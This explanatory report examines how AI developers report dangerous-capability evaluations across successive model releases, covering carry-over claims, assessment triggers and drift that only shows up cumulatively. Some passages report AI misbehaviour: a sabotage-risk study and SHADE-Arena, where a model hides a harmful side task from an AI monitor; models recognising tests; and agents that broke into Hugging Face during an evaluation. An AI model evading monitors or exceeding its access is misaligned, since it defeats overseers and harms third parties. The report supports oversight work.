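# Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations across successive AI model releases

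## What capability reports are and how a risk can fall between them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests around the time of a release and publish the results in a document about the new model, usually called a "system card" or "model card". Here, "model report" means either one. Much of what outsiders know about a particular model's dangers comes from its model report.

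A developer usually writes one such report per model or model family, but people can use several of its models at once, and it may release another within weeks. Readers who want to know how dangerous the developer's models are as a whole have to work it out from the series of reports. Even if every report is correct, the series may not give them enough information to do so.

### How a test score becomes a public claim

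According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, the danger of a skill depends on how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. An impressive skill is therefore not always dangerous. An expert with a laboratory and a novice with a laptop start with different knowledge and equipment, so the same model can help one of them far more than the other.

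In biology, a common test is a set of questions about laboratory work. The tester might describe a procedure that went wrong, ask the model to find the mistake, and compare its answers with those of human experts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one such set, TroubleshootingBench, which draws on errors from real laboratory experience. A more expensive design is the uplift study, in which some volunteers use the model and others don't. The results can differ depending on the task. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, with 153 participants doing actual laboratory work, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task.

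In a typical cyber test, evaluators put the model into an isolated copy of a computer network, give it tools, and record how far it gets without human help.

All these scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what model reports should contain, points out that readers often cannot tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or weak elicitation.

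The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, which is a predefined level at which it has promised stronger safeguards or further analysis. Most of these thresholds are described in words, not numbers. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known threat, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. No test score is equivalent to that phrase, so somebody has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

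OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 illustrates the whole path from evaluation to release decisions. In early August, internal tests showed large gains in coding and hacking. Based on those results and expert opinion, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its scheme. It announced this within a day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This judgement affected the release, because OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards at this level, including safeguards during development. In November the company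 released GPT-6 Cyber, a related model with the same rating, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Publication is the last step. At OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, executives use both to decide on the release, and the company plans to publish them with the launch. Some information is lost at every stage. Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* traces how a developer files a result under a risk category, measures it against a threshold, adds caveats, and finally turns it into a sentence about capability or deployment. A reader who gets mainly that sentence has little to compare with the sentence about the next model. *What do model reports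 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked recent reports against the STREAM standard and found that all of them had gaps, and that none did well at listing elicitation conditions in detail.

### The documents and their history

Researchers proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model, covering its intended use, evaluation and performance under various conditions. That same year, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published a small version in February but withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Anthropic issued the first safety framework in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write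 one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so.

A framework applies to all of a company's models, and a company may have more than one framework. OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote with regulatory obligations in mind.

The system card deals with a model or a family. It can run to a few pages or a few hundred: for Gemini 4 Argon, Google issued a 14-page model card and a separate safety report of 217 pages, by the count of the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*. When a developer changes a model without replacing it, it may write an addendum, a shorter document that relies on the original card for whatever it does not repeat. (The EU's code of practice uses "Model Report", with capitals, for something else, a confidential document for the regulator.)

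The newest type is the company-wide risk report, which assesses the risk from all of a developer's relevant models together. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Each report takes into account models and events up to its coverage date.

### When every report is accurate and the series misleads

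In a hypothetical case, a novice without AI has a 5% chance of completing some dangerous procedure. A developer releases five successive models, each of which raises that chance by three percentage points. In each report, the developer compares the new model with a reference model, always the previous release, and writes that the difference is small. Each statement is correct, but after the fifth release the novice's chance is 20%, four times the original, and none of the five comparisons shows this total increase.

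The three points represent marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from the developer's earlier models or competitors' models. The fifteen points represent overall risk, the total risk from the developer's models compared with a world without them. Cumulative risk is a broader term for the combined risk from several models, capabilities or developers over a period.

The question is whether someone can read every report in a series, find only true statements, and still badly misjudge the overall risk. In the invented case, that depends on what else the developer published. If each report also gives the absolute figure (8%, 11%, 14% and so on) and the 5% baseline, a reader can subtract the baseline. If the developer replaced the test after the third model, the series has two scales, and outsiders may have no way to compare results across them. Some facts may also appear in no report, such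 as what a person could do with two of the models together.

Split disclosure means spreading facts about one risk across several reports, intentionally or not, so that no single report contains them all. A careful reader can sometimes combine these facts, but can't recover any that the developer never wrote down.

The same problem can arise with a single model. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards, since either set alone can mislead. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are one base model in two configurations, as Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) explains. Fable has filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos runs without some of them. Anthropic described both in one system card for version 5. If it had written separate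 cards, someone who read only the Fable card might have learned rather little about what the underlying model can do.

A risk can fall between reports in at least five ways:

- Nothing triggers a report, because the developer makes a carry-over claim (a statement that an earlier model's test results or risk assessment also hold for the new one) or because it keeps the model for internal deployment, meaning use inside the company before or without public release.
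- The developer compares each model only with the last one, and a run of small steps never appears as one large step.
- The tests change, often because of saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer registers gains, and the developer has no anchor test, one that it runs unchanged on many models, to connect old scores with new.
- The developer assesses its models singly, although a user can combine them or turn to another when one refuses.
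- Different readers hold different parts of the evidence, and none of them has enough to see the total.

Signs of several of these are easy to find. Anthropic's staff make heavy use of "Model 2", a system the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which cites the company-wide risk report of August 2026. Reports tied strictly to releases would not have covered it. For its o3 model, OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, as an open-ended test. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more valuable, but outsiders can follow them only if the developer documents them well.

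There is often a decent reason to give different readers different evidence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers to share general findings widely but reserve detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies, because too much detail could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party, and include that party's statement in the report. At least one outsider would then have seen both the public and the withheld evidence.

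### Whether anyone splits reports on purpose

Some partial reports are early instalments. OpenAI's first post about Astra reported an unfinished assessment, and a fuller post followed 25 days later and linked back to the first. Had the company waited, network defenders would have had 25 days' less warning. It helped that the alarming part came first, because a reader who stopped there would have erred towards caution. A reassuring first instalment would do more damage, especially if the rest came late or never.

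For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a preview system card and said it would update the card when the models became generally available. Promises like this are easier to check if the developer gives dates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that includes a timeline from test to publication, who received results at each stage, and whether evaluators ran unreported tests on earlier versions.

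Other gaps probably arise from the pace of releases, without anyone intending them. ConductAtlas's copy of OpenAI's safety page lists a GPT-5.2-Codex addendum to the GPT-5.2 card, which is itself an update to the GPT-5 card. Judging by the titles, a reader needs all three documents for a full account of one coding model. McCaslin and colleagues note that many in-house and external teams run and review the tests under intense time pressure. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes "living" system cards that would record updates and repaired hazards across releases, like a software changelog. Meanwhile, outsiders connect some of the reports themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, compares that card with four earlier ones from the same company.

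Some facts also don't clearly belong in a report about one model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Several models shared this safeguard, and Anthropic described the lapse in its company-wide report of August 2026.

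Deliberate splitting would mean that a developer arranges its reports so that readers underestimate the total risk, for example by releasing a worrying result in pieces that each look harmless, or by comparing a new model with whichever earlier one makes the advance look small. A brief search of the web, research papers and the news found no proven case of an AI developer doing this.

The closest examples involve other kinds of selective reporting. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that tried many variants of a model to do well on a general benchmark, or compared their own scores with competitors' outdated ones. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues treated similar conduct in safety reporting as a future possibility. thezvi accuses Google of switching its comparison between two older Gemini models so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy (flattering the user). This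 is one commentator's reading of a single report, and it does not establish intent.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that nobody does it, since proof of intent would normally have to come from internal records that outsiders rarely see. In other industries, such conduct can stay hidden for years. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

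## What triggers a new report and what is carried over from an old one

Developers' own rules don't require full testing of every model, so a model can lack a full report even when nobody is hiding anything. For each change, the developer decides whether to test the model and whether to publish anything. It can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results, or publish a new document based mostly on tests of an older model.

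### A rule with numbers in it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect in May 2025. Under it, staff gave a model a preliminary assessment to find out whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had gone through a comprehensive one. They did this for new models and, as needed, for existing ones. A model counted as notably more capable if either of these was true:

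- On automated tests in risky domains, it had improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold rise in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as an increase in training computation. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, it has four times the old model's effective compute, even if part of the gain came from better algorithms.

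Whether a release reaches the fourfold threshold depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No release would come close to a fourfold increase over its immediate predecessor, but the first four would have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so the fourth would trigger a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic measured from the last fully assessed model, so small increases in effective compute could not add up indefinitely without a new comprehensive assessment.

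This works only for gains that effective compute captures. Anthropic defined the measure for pretrained models, before any fine-tuning. But a company can also improve a product by fine-tuning the old model, writing better prompts or putting the model inside better agent software. Anthropic had no metric for those gains, so it counted them in calendar time. If a developer released a slightly better fine-tune of the same pretrained model every month, the compute multiple would stay at one, but the rule would still require a comprehensive assessment by the sixth month.

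Calendar time is a crude measure of progress, since six months of rapid gains count the same as six months of slow ones. A model just under both limits could have almost four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, plus nearly six months of fine-tuning. Anthropic allowed for some of this by requiring staff to forecast informally, in each comprehensive assessment, how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready.

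A comprehensive assessment required staff to map the likely ways someone could cause harm with the model, test versions without safety training, and consider the prompting, fine-tuning and software that a realistic attacker would have. Ideally they would finish within about a month. The resulting Capability Report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and to the board if those two decided to deploy the model. Anthropic promised to publish key materials with sensitive information removed.

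### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, the fourfold rise and the six months of fine-tuning no longer trigger an assessment. The company now publishes a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It gives no figure for "significantly". The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (a model in a sensitive role acting against its operators' wishes) and automated research.

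Under this wording, small capability gains can sometimes add up unnoticed. Suppose Anthropic has published a risk analysis of model A and then releases B and C, each a little more capable than the last. If it publishes nothing about B's risks, it must compare C with A, and the combined gain may be large enough to count. But a system card can also serve as a public analysis, and the rule doesn't specify how thorough the analysis must be. Once B's card has discussed these risks, even briefly, C only has to be similar to B.

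The scheduled company-wide risk report covers every publicly deployed model, so accumulated change that hasn't triggered a separate report should still appear there within about half a year. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in that report and to justify the groupings. Each grouping is a claim that evidence about one model carries over to the others in the group.

Outsiders may not have lost much when the numerical triggers were removed, because they could not calculate effective compute from published information, and Anthropic had called its measurement an open research question. Employees probably lost more. They could once have argued for a full assessment by pointing to the date of the last one, which is harder to dispute than a judgement about significance.

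### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's trigger also depends on judgement. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses that threshold's risks. Its examples include frontier models for outside release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and minor updates whose capabilities rise unexpectedly. Detecting an unexpected rise requires tests, so even a minor update needs at least some brief testing.

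Google DeepMind moved from numbers to words, as Anthropic did. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model's first external deployment. It reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In a long run of updates, the outcome depends on which earlier version Google uses for the comparison. (Legislators and regulators have to draw the same line, as with the EU's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models and California's "substantially modified" test.)

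OpenAI's practice in the summer of 2026 better illustrates what each kind of change leads to. It published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) when it gave the models to a small group of partners, a limited release requested by the US government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later. The company published an update document in August and then its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to which it later added two appendices.

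| Date in 2026 | What changed | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Preview system card |
| 9 July | Launch of the same three models | Full system card |
| 6 August | Updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Separate update document |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Full system card |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to Astra's card |
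| 29 September | Dots, a product that runs on Astra | Another appendix to Astra's card |

A new model doesn't always get its own system card. OpenAI reported the results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, both new models, in an appendix to a third model's card. The appendix contains new results on biology, hacking and alignment, but someone looking for a "GPT-6 Sol system card" could miss it.

Dots are always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and they involved no new model. A rule based only on training or test scores would have missed this change, although a model that runs constantly with its own computer can do things it can't do in a chat window.

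In August, by contrast, OpenAI changed the models but kept their names. It described the new versions in the update document and relied on the July card for safeguards. Anyone who uses "GPT-5.6 Sol" as a reference model therefore has to check which version is meant. In Astra's card, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch.

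### A risk report with conditions for later models

In October 2025 Anthropic tried to set out in advance when an old assessment would cover a new model. It did so in a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, meaning the risk that the model would, of its own accord, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). The company judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Its policy did not yet require such a report, and it treated this one as practice for stronger models.

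The argument rested largely on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide what it was doing, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. A later model might break any of them. Anthropic therefore listed 13 claims that its conclusion depended on, with examples of what would put each in doubt unless further evidence settled the matter. They included the following:

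- Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely without a new alignment audit, a set of tests for harmful goals and behaviour. Very small patches are exempt if they use less than 5% of the evaluated model's fine-tuning compute and staff don't expect them to change its alignment.
- A new model's reasoning improves on Opus 4's by at least three months' worth of early-2025 frontier progress.
- A new method cuts the failure rate on any of the sabotage tests to less than half of Opus 4's.
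- Fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of what the model does in a setting where it could cause serious harm.
- A new model goes through at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the previous covered model, or its pretraining brings gains equal to a fivefold increase in compute.

Anthropic then applied the conditions to the models it had released in the meantime and decided that Opus 4.1 was covered. Staff had run a lighter alignment audit, which included an automated auditor and SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must finish a hidden harmful task alongside an innocent one without alerting an AI monitor. They found no major new concerns and no increase in ability on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic also expected Opus 4.1 to behave much like Opus 4 because of how it had built the model. For six of the 13 claims, the company wrote only that nothing had changed.

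The report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already public when Anthropic finalised it, so it was out of date for part of the company's range from the start. Sonnet was more capable, and both models more often recognised when they were being tested (evaluation awareness). That undermines the old argument, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only for the test. Anthropic thought that at least minor revisions would be necessary. It could easily have applied the old conclusion to the newer models, and the fact that it didn't is some evidence that the conditions influenced its decision.

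For Opus 4.1, the evidence fits a claim of similarity fairly well. Anthropic reran the most relevant tests and explained why it expected the other results to hold. But readers got only a verbal summary of the SHADE-Arena result, and Anthropic redacted some details of how much Opus 4.1 had improved. METR, an outside reviewer of the report, could see the redacted text. To check the claim themselves, other readers would need both models' scores on the same tests and an estimate of the difference in training.

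Some of the conditions were also loose. With access to a hidden scratchpad, Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of its SHADE-Arena attempts and failed in 74%. A new method would have to raise the success rate above 63% to halve that failure rate. The sabotage success rate could therefore more than double without breaching this condition, although another condition might apply first.

The comparisons also start from different models. Anthropic measured reasoning gains from Opus 4, so gains across successive models add up, but it measured training scale from the previous covered model, so that limit resets each time. Three successors, each with four times as much reinforcement learning as the last, would all stay below the fivefold limit, even though the third would have had 64 times as much as Opus 4. That third model would very likely fail the reasoning condition. Without a condition tied to Opus 4,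 though, Anthropic could carry the assessment over from model to model with no limit on the total change.

### Carrying results from one OpenAI model to another

GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of the two models in the September appendix, was not tested separately for "Critical" biological capability. OpenAI considered this unnecessary because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the "High" level, which are easier, and Sol had stayed below every threshold in the Critical tests. The reasoning is that if Luna is weaker than a model that didn't reach Critical, it hasn't reached Critical either.

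Claiming that a new model is weaker than a tested one is safer than claiming that it is only slightly stronger than an old one. However many models OpenAI clears this way, each must be weaker than one it has tested, so small increases can't accumulate. The reasoning assumes that a model that does worse on the easier tests will also do worse on the harder ones, and OpenAI's table gives some reason to doubt this. GPT-6 Astra is the company's most capable released model, yet GPT-6 Sol scored slightly better on two of the four Critical tests. In predicting how well modified virus shells would package their contents, Sol scored 0.534 and Astra 0.528.

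Luna's exemption is still reasonable, mainly because none of the tested models came very near the thresholds. The test with the closest results had a threshold of 0.600. On another test, predicting a protein's function, Astra scored highest with 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. If a tested model had come within a hundredth of a threshold, OpenAI would have needed to run the Critical tests on Luna as well.

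OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and Luna "High" for biology and hacking, as it had rated their GPT-5.6 counterparts, and also carried over those models' safeguards. To find the details of Sol's safeguards, a reader has to start in the appendix to Astra's card and go back to the GPT-5.6 card.

To carry over an old report's conclusions, a developer has to show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one and that the safeguards work as well on it. The results on hacking are mixed. In ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks on software flaws, the new model, GPT-6 Sol, succeeded on 22.1% of challenges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol got up to 30.3%, but only by producing far more text. GPT-6 Sol did better when the two produced similar amounts. Switching to the new model might therefore help an attacker on a tight budget, but not one who can easily pay for the extra text.

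OpenAI did retest how safely the models themselves respond, and some scores rose while others fell. On the most severe biology requests, Sol's safety score rose from 0.943 to 0.998. On hacking requests in ordinary chat, it fell from 0.983 to 0.957, and Luna's fell from 0.986 to 0.951. OpenAI called these declines modest and pointed to its other layers of protection. The declines are small, but OpenAI would have missed them if it had assumed that the old results still held.

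The same applies to the October 2026 update of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. For the September results to carry over, OpenAI would need to rerun the safety-response tests and the main capability tests on the updated versions and publish both sets of scores. If the new scores were a little higher, OpenAI should compare them with those of the last version that went through the Critical tests, which for Luna is GPT-5.6 Sol.

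OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro largely through the standard GPT-5.5. (The card for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover that generation's Pro version.) Pro versions use more computation on each answer. If the underlying model is the same, alignment and refusal results can reasonably carry over, with some spot checks. Capability scores are harder to transfer because extra computation can raise them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitGym result suggests. OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, but a Pro version may be able to exceed the standard version's bound. At a minimum, OpenAI would need to run the Pro version on the tests where the standard version came closest to a threshold.

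### Models that never launch

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a model for long tasks with many steps, and it later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. If a system card comes out only with a launch, neither model gets one.

A company can still test and restrict a model it has not released. While Astra was internal, OpenAI encrypted its saved copies, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also paused work that did not comply. But the system card describing these controls came out with the launch on 3 September. If OpenAI had shelved Astra too, outsiders would have depended on whatever else it chose to publish.

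A model kept inside the company still poses a risk because staff may give it access to sensitive systems, someone may steal it, or it may do damage during testing. OpenAI introduced some of these controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The rule is meant for systems like its unreleased Model 2. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so a slow internal assessment delays publication. The rule also excludes internal models whose only major advance is in hacking or biology. This exclusion makes some sense because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, but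 that protection fails if someone steals the model.

### Why developers don't test everything in full

Developers have a good reason not to run every test on every update. Anthropic's policy once called for a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated fine-tuning gains, but in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The company was explaining why it relaxed its own rule, but its explanation is plausible because the people who run the tests are often the ones who would design better ones.

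Between 26 June and 29 September, OpenAI published documents for six launches or changes. If each had needed a month of full testing by the same team, the work would have taken six months, about twice as long as that period. Users would also have had to wait longer for updates that improve safeguards. For a model like Luna, which is clearly weaker than one already tested, the extra testing would probably have taught evaluators very little.

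This is a strong argument against full tests for every update, but a much weaker one against rules that count accumulated change. Anthropic's six-month clause allowed small updates without full testing and required a comprehensive assessment only when enough of them had accumulated. The argument also doesn't justify leaving updates unrecorded. OpenAI already keeps a dated change log in Astra's card. For each update, it could add which version last went through full testing and when. This would take little staff time and would show readers how much had changed since then.

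## Judging each model against the one before it

Reports that compare each new model only with the last one can leave readers unsure how much a developer's models have advanced across releases, even if the developer tests every model in full.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer calls a model "materially more capable" only if it gains at least L points on some test over the previous model. Write d₁ for the first gain, d₂ for the second, and so on. If every gain is below L, no model ever counts as materially more capable. But over n steps, all we know about the total gain is that

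d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ < n × L

and it can come very close to n × L. With a limit of 10 points, five steps can add up to almost 50.

In an invented example, six successive models attempt the same 100 hacking tasks, and the developer's limit is 10 points:

| Model | Score | Gain over previous model | z | Gain over model 1 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 18% | 8 points | 1.6 | 8 points | 1.6 |
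| 3 | 26% | 8 points | 1.4 | 16 points | 3.0 |
| 4 | 34% | 8 points | 1.2 | 24 points | 4.3 |
| 5 | 42% | 8 points | 1.2 | 32 points | 5.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 8 points | 1.1 | 40 points | 6.9 |

The z columns compare each gain with the noise in the test. A model that solves 18 of these tasks might have solved 15 or 21 of another 100 like them, so part of any difference between two models could be luck. If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

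SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. Dividing the difference by SE gives z. By the usual convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96. For the first step, SE is √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100), or 0.0487, and 0.08 divided by 0.0487 is about 1.6.

None of the five steps reaches a z of 1.96, so the developer could truthfully write five times in a row that the gain was below its limit and not statistically significant. The 40-point gain from the first model to the sixth has a z of 6.9, which chance alone would almost never produce. If the developer had kept model 1 as its reference, the gain would have exceeded the limit and been statistically significant by model 3.

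A fixed alarm threshold also works. If the developer sets it at 40%, model 5 crosses it with 42%, regardless of model 4's score. A cautious developer would raise the alarm at model 4. It scored 34%, but the margin of error is about nine points either way, so its true success rate could already be above 40%.

The formula for SE doesn't account for the fact that all six models attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for every model, so two models' results rise and fall together. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If the new model solves everything the old one did plus eight more tasks, all eight differences favour the new model. For two equally able models, the probability of a result that one-sided is less than 1%. If the new model gains ten tasks and loses two, the result is still significant. If it gains 20 and loses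 12, the net gain is also eight tasks, but it could easily be luck. Outsiders can run this test only if the developer publishes results task by task, or at least the numbers of tasks gained and lost.

More tasks would also help. With the same percentages on 300 tasks, every step would be just about significant even without pairing, but still below the developer's 10-point limit.

### The same drift in drug trials

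Medical statisticians call a similar problem "bio-creep". It can arise from non-inferiority trials, in which researchers try to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. They often use this design when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. A slightly less effective drug may still be worth having if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

Small losses can add up when each new drug becomes the comparator for the next trial. Suppose 40% of patients recover on a placebo and 60% on the first drug, and the margin allows a new drug to be up to five points worse than its comparator. If each new drug is four points worse than the one before, the sixth drug is no better than the placebo. Real drift would usually be slower, because showing that a drug four points worse is within a five-point margin takes a very large trial. The usual protection is to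 keep comparing new drugs with the best established one, and to choose a margin that preserves a good part of its proven advantage over placebo.

Non-inferiority trials also put the burden of proof on the researchers, who have to rule out a difference larger than the margin, so a small, noisy trial will usually fail. By contrast, a developer that only has to report "no significant difference" benefits from a small, noisy test. In the six-model example, the 95% confidence interval for the first step runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the developer can't rule out that model 2's gain over model 1 exceeds the 10-point limit. The same is true of each later step. Under the drug-trial rule, the developer couldn't report any of these models as "not materially more capable" than the one before it.

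### Anthropic's Opus models and biological weapons

Anthropic avoids the simplest version of this problem by judging a new Opus model mainly against the company's strongest model, not just against the previous Opus. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April that was not generally available.

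Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It meets CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 4.8 as possibly meeting CB-1 and applies safeguards accordingly, so the remaining question was whether it met CB-2.

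To assess Opus 4.8 against the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It skipped uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic had done both with Mythos Preview and judged that it fell short of CB-2 because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.

This comparison is sound because Anthropic had assessed the reference model, Mythos Preview, directly against the threshold, and the new model, Opus 4.8, was mostly weaker. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on a set of virology questions, compared with 0.574 for Mythos Preview. On two long tasks about designing and producing a virus, Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89, compared with 0.81 and 0.94. The threshold's baseline also stays the same across releases, since Anthropic measures each model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

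Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview, the reference model, on two of the weapons-related tests, and Anthropic had to explain why these results didn't count. In one test, models design DNA fragments to get past the screening done by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic says Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach that the automated grader wrongly penalised. If so, the reference score was too low, which made Opus 4.8 look stronger by comparison. A reference score that was too high would have hidden a real gain.

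In the other test, a model predicts how well RNA sequences perform an unknown function. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly better (0.786 against 0.768), so Anthropic added a measure that covers only the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 did much worse (−0.029 against 0.214). The added measure makes sense because a designer would build only the top candidates. Still, a developer that tries enough measures can usually find one on which its new model does worse, so it's better to choose the measure in advance. To its credit, Anthropic reported the new measure again for its next Opus model.

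Anthropic also reworded CB-2 between the two assessments and called the change a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the new version is strictly harder to meet. Even if he is right, the comparison still holds, because a model that falls short of an easier threshold also falls short of a harder one.

The case for skipping tests with human participants is weaker for Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares the model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic again skipped those tests on the grounds that Opus 5 did not push the frontier any further. But this time the new model did not trail on the automated tests. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology questions, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5. It was also modestly better at designing and predicting RNA sequences from scratch, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which modified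 virus shells would assemble.

Anthropic based its conclusion partly on a different kind of test, in which the models had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic says the model kept getting stuck in loops of checking its own work.

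There were three runs in total, two with Opus 5 and only one with Mythos 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't done these experiments at scale. The results may also understate what Opus 5 can do. Both of its runs used high effort settings, and Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* mentions suggestions that the model can do better with less effort. A human user could also step in when the model got stuck.

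How much this matters depends on how close Mythos 5 was to the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had rightly assessed the reference model against a fixed threshold, but the margin was small. If Mythos 5 was just below CB-2 and Opus 5 was slightly better than Mythos 5, Opus 5 could be above it. Expert red-teaming would have been most useful in this situation.

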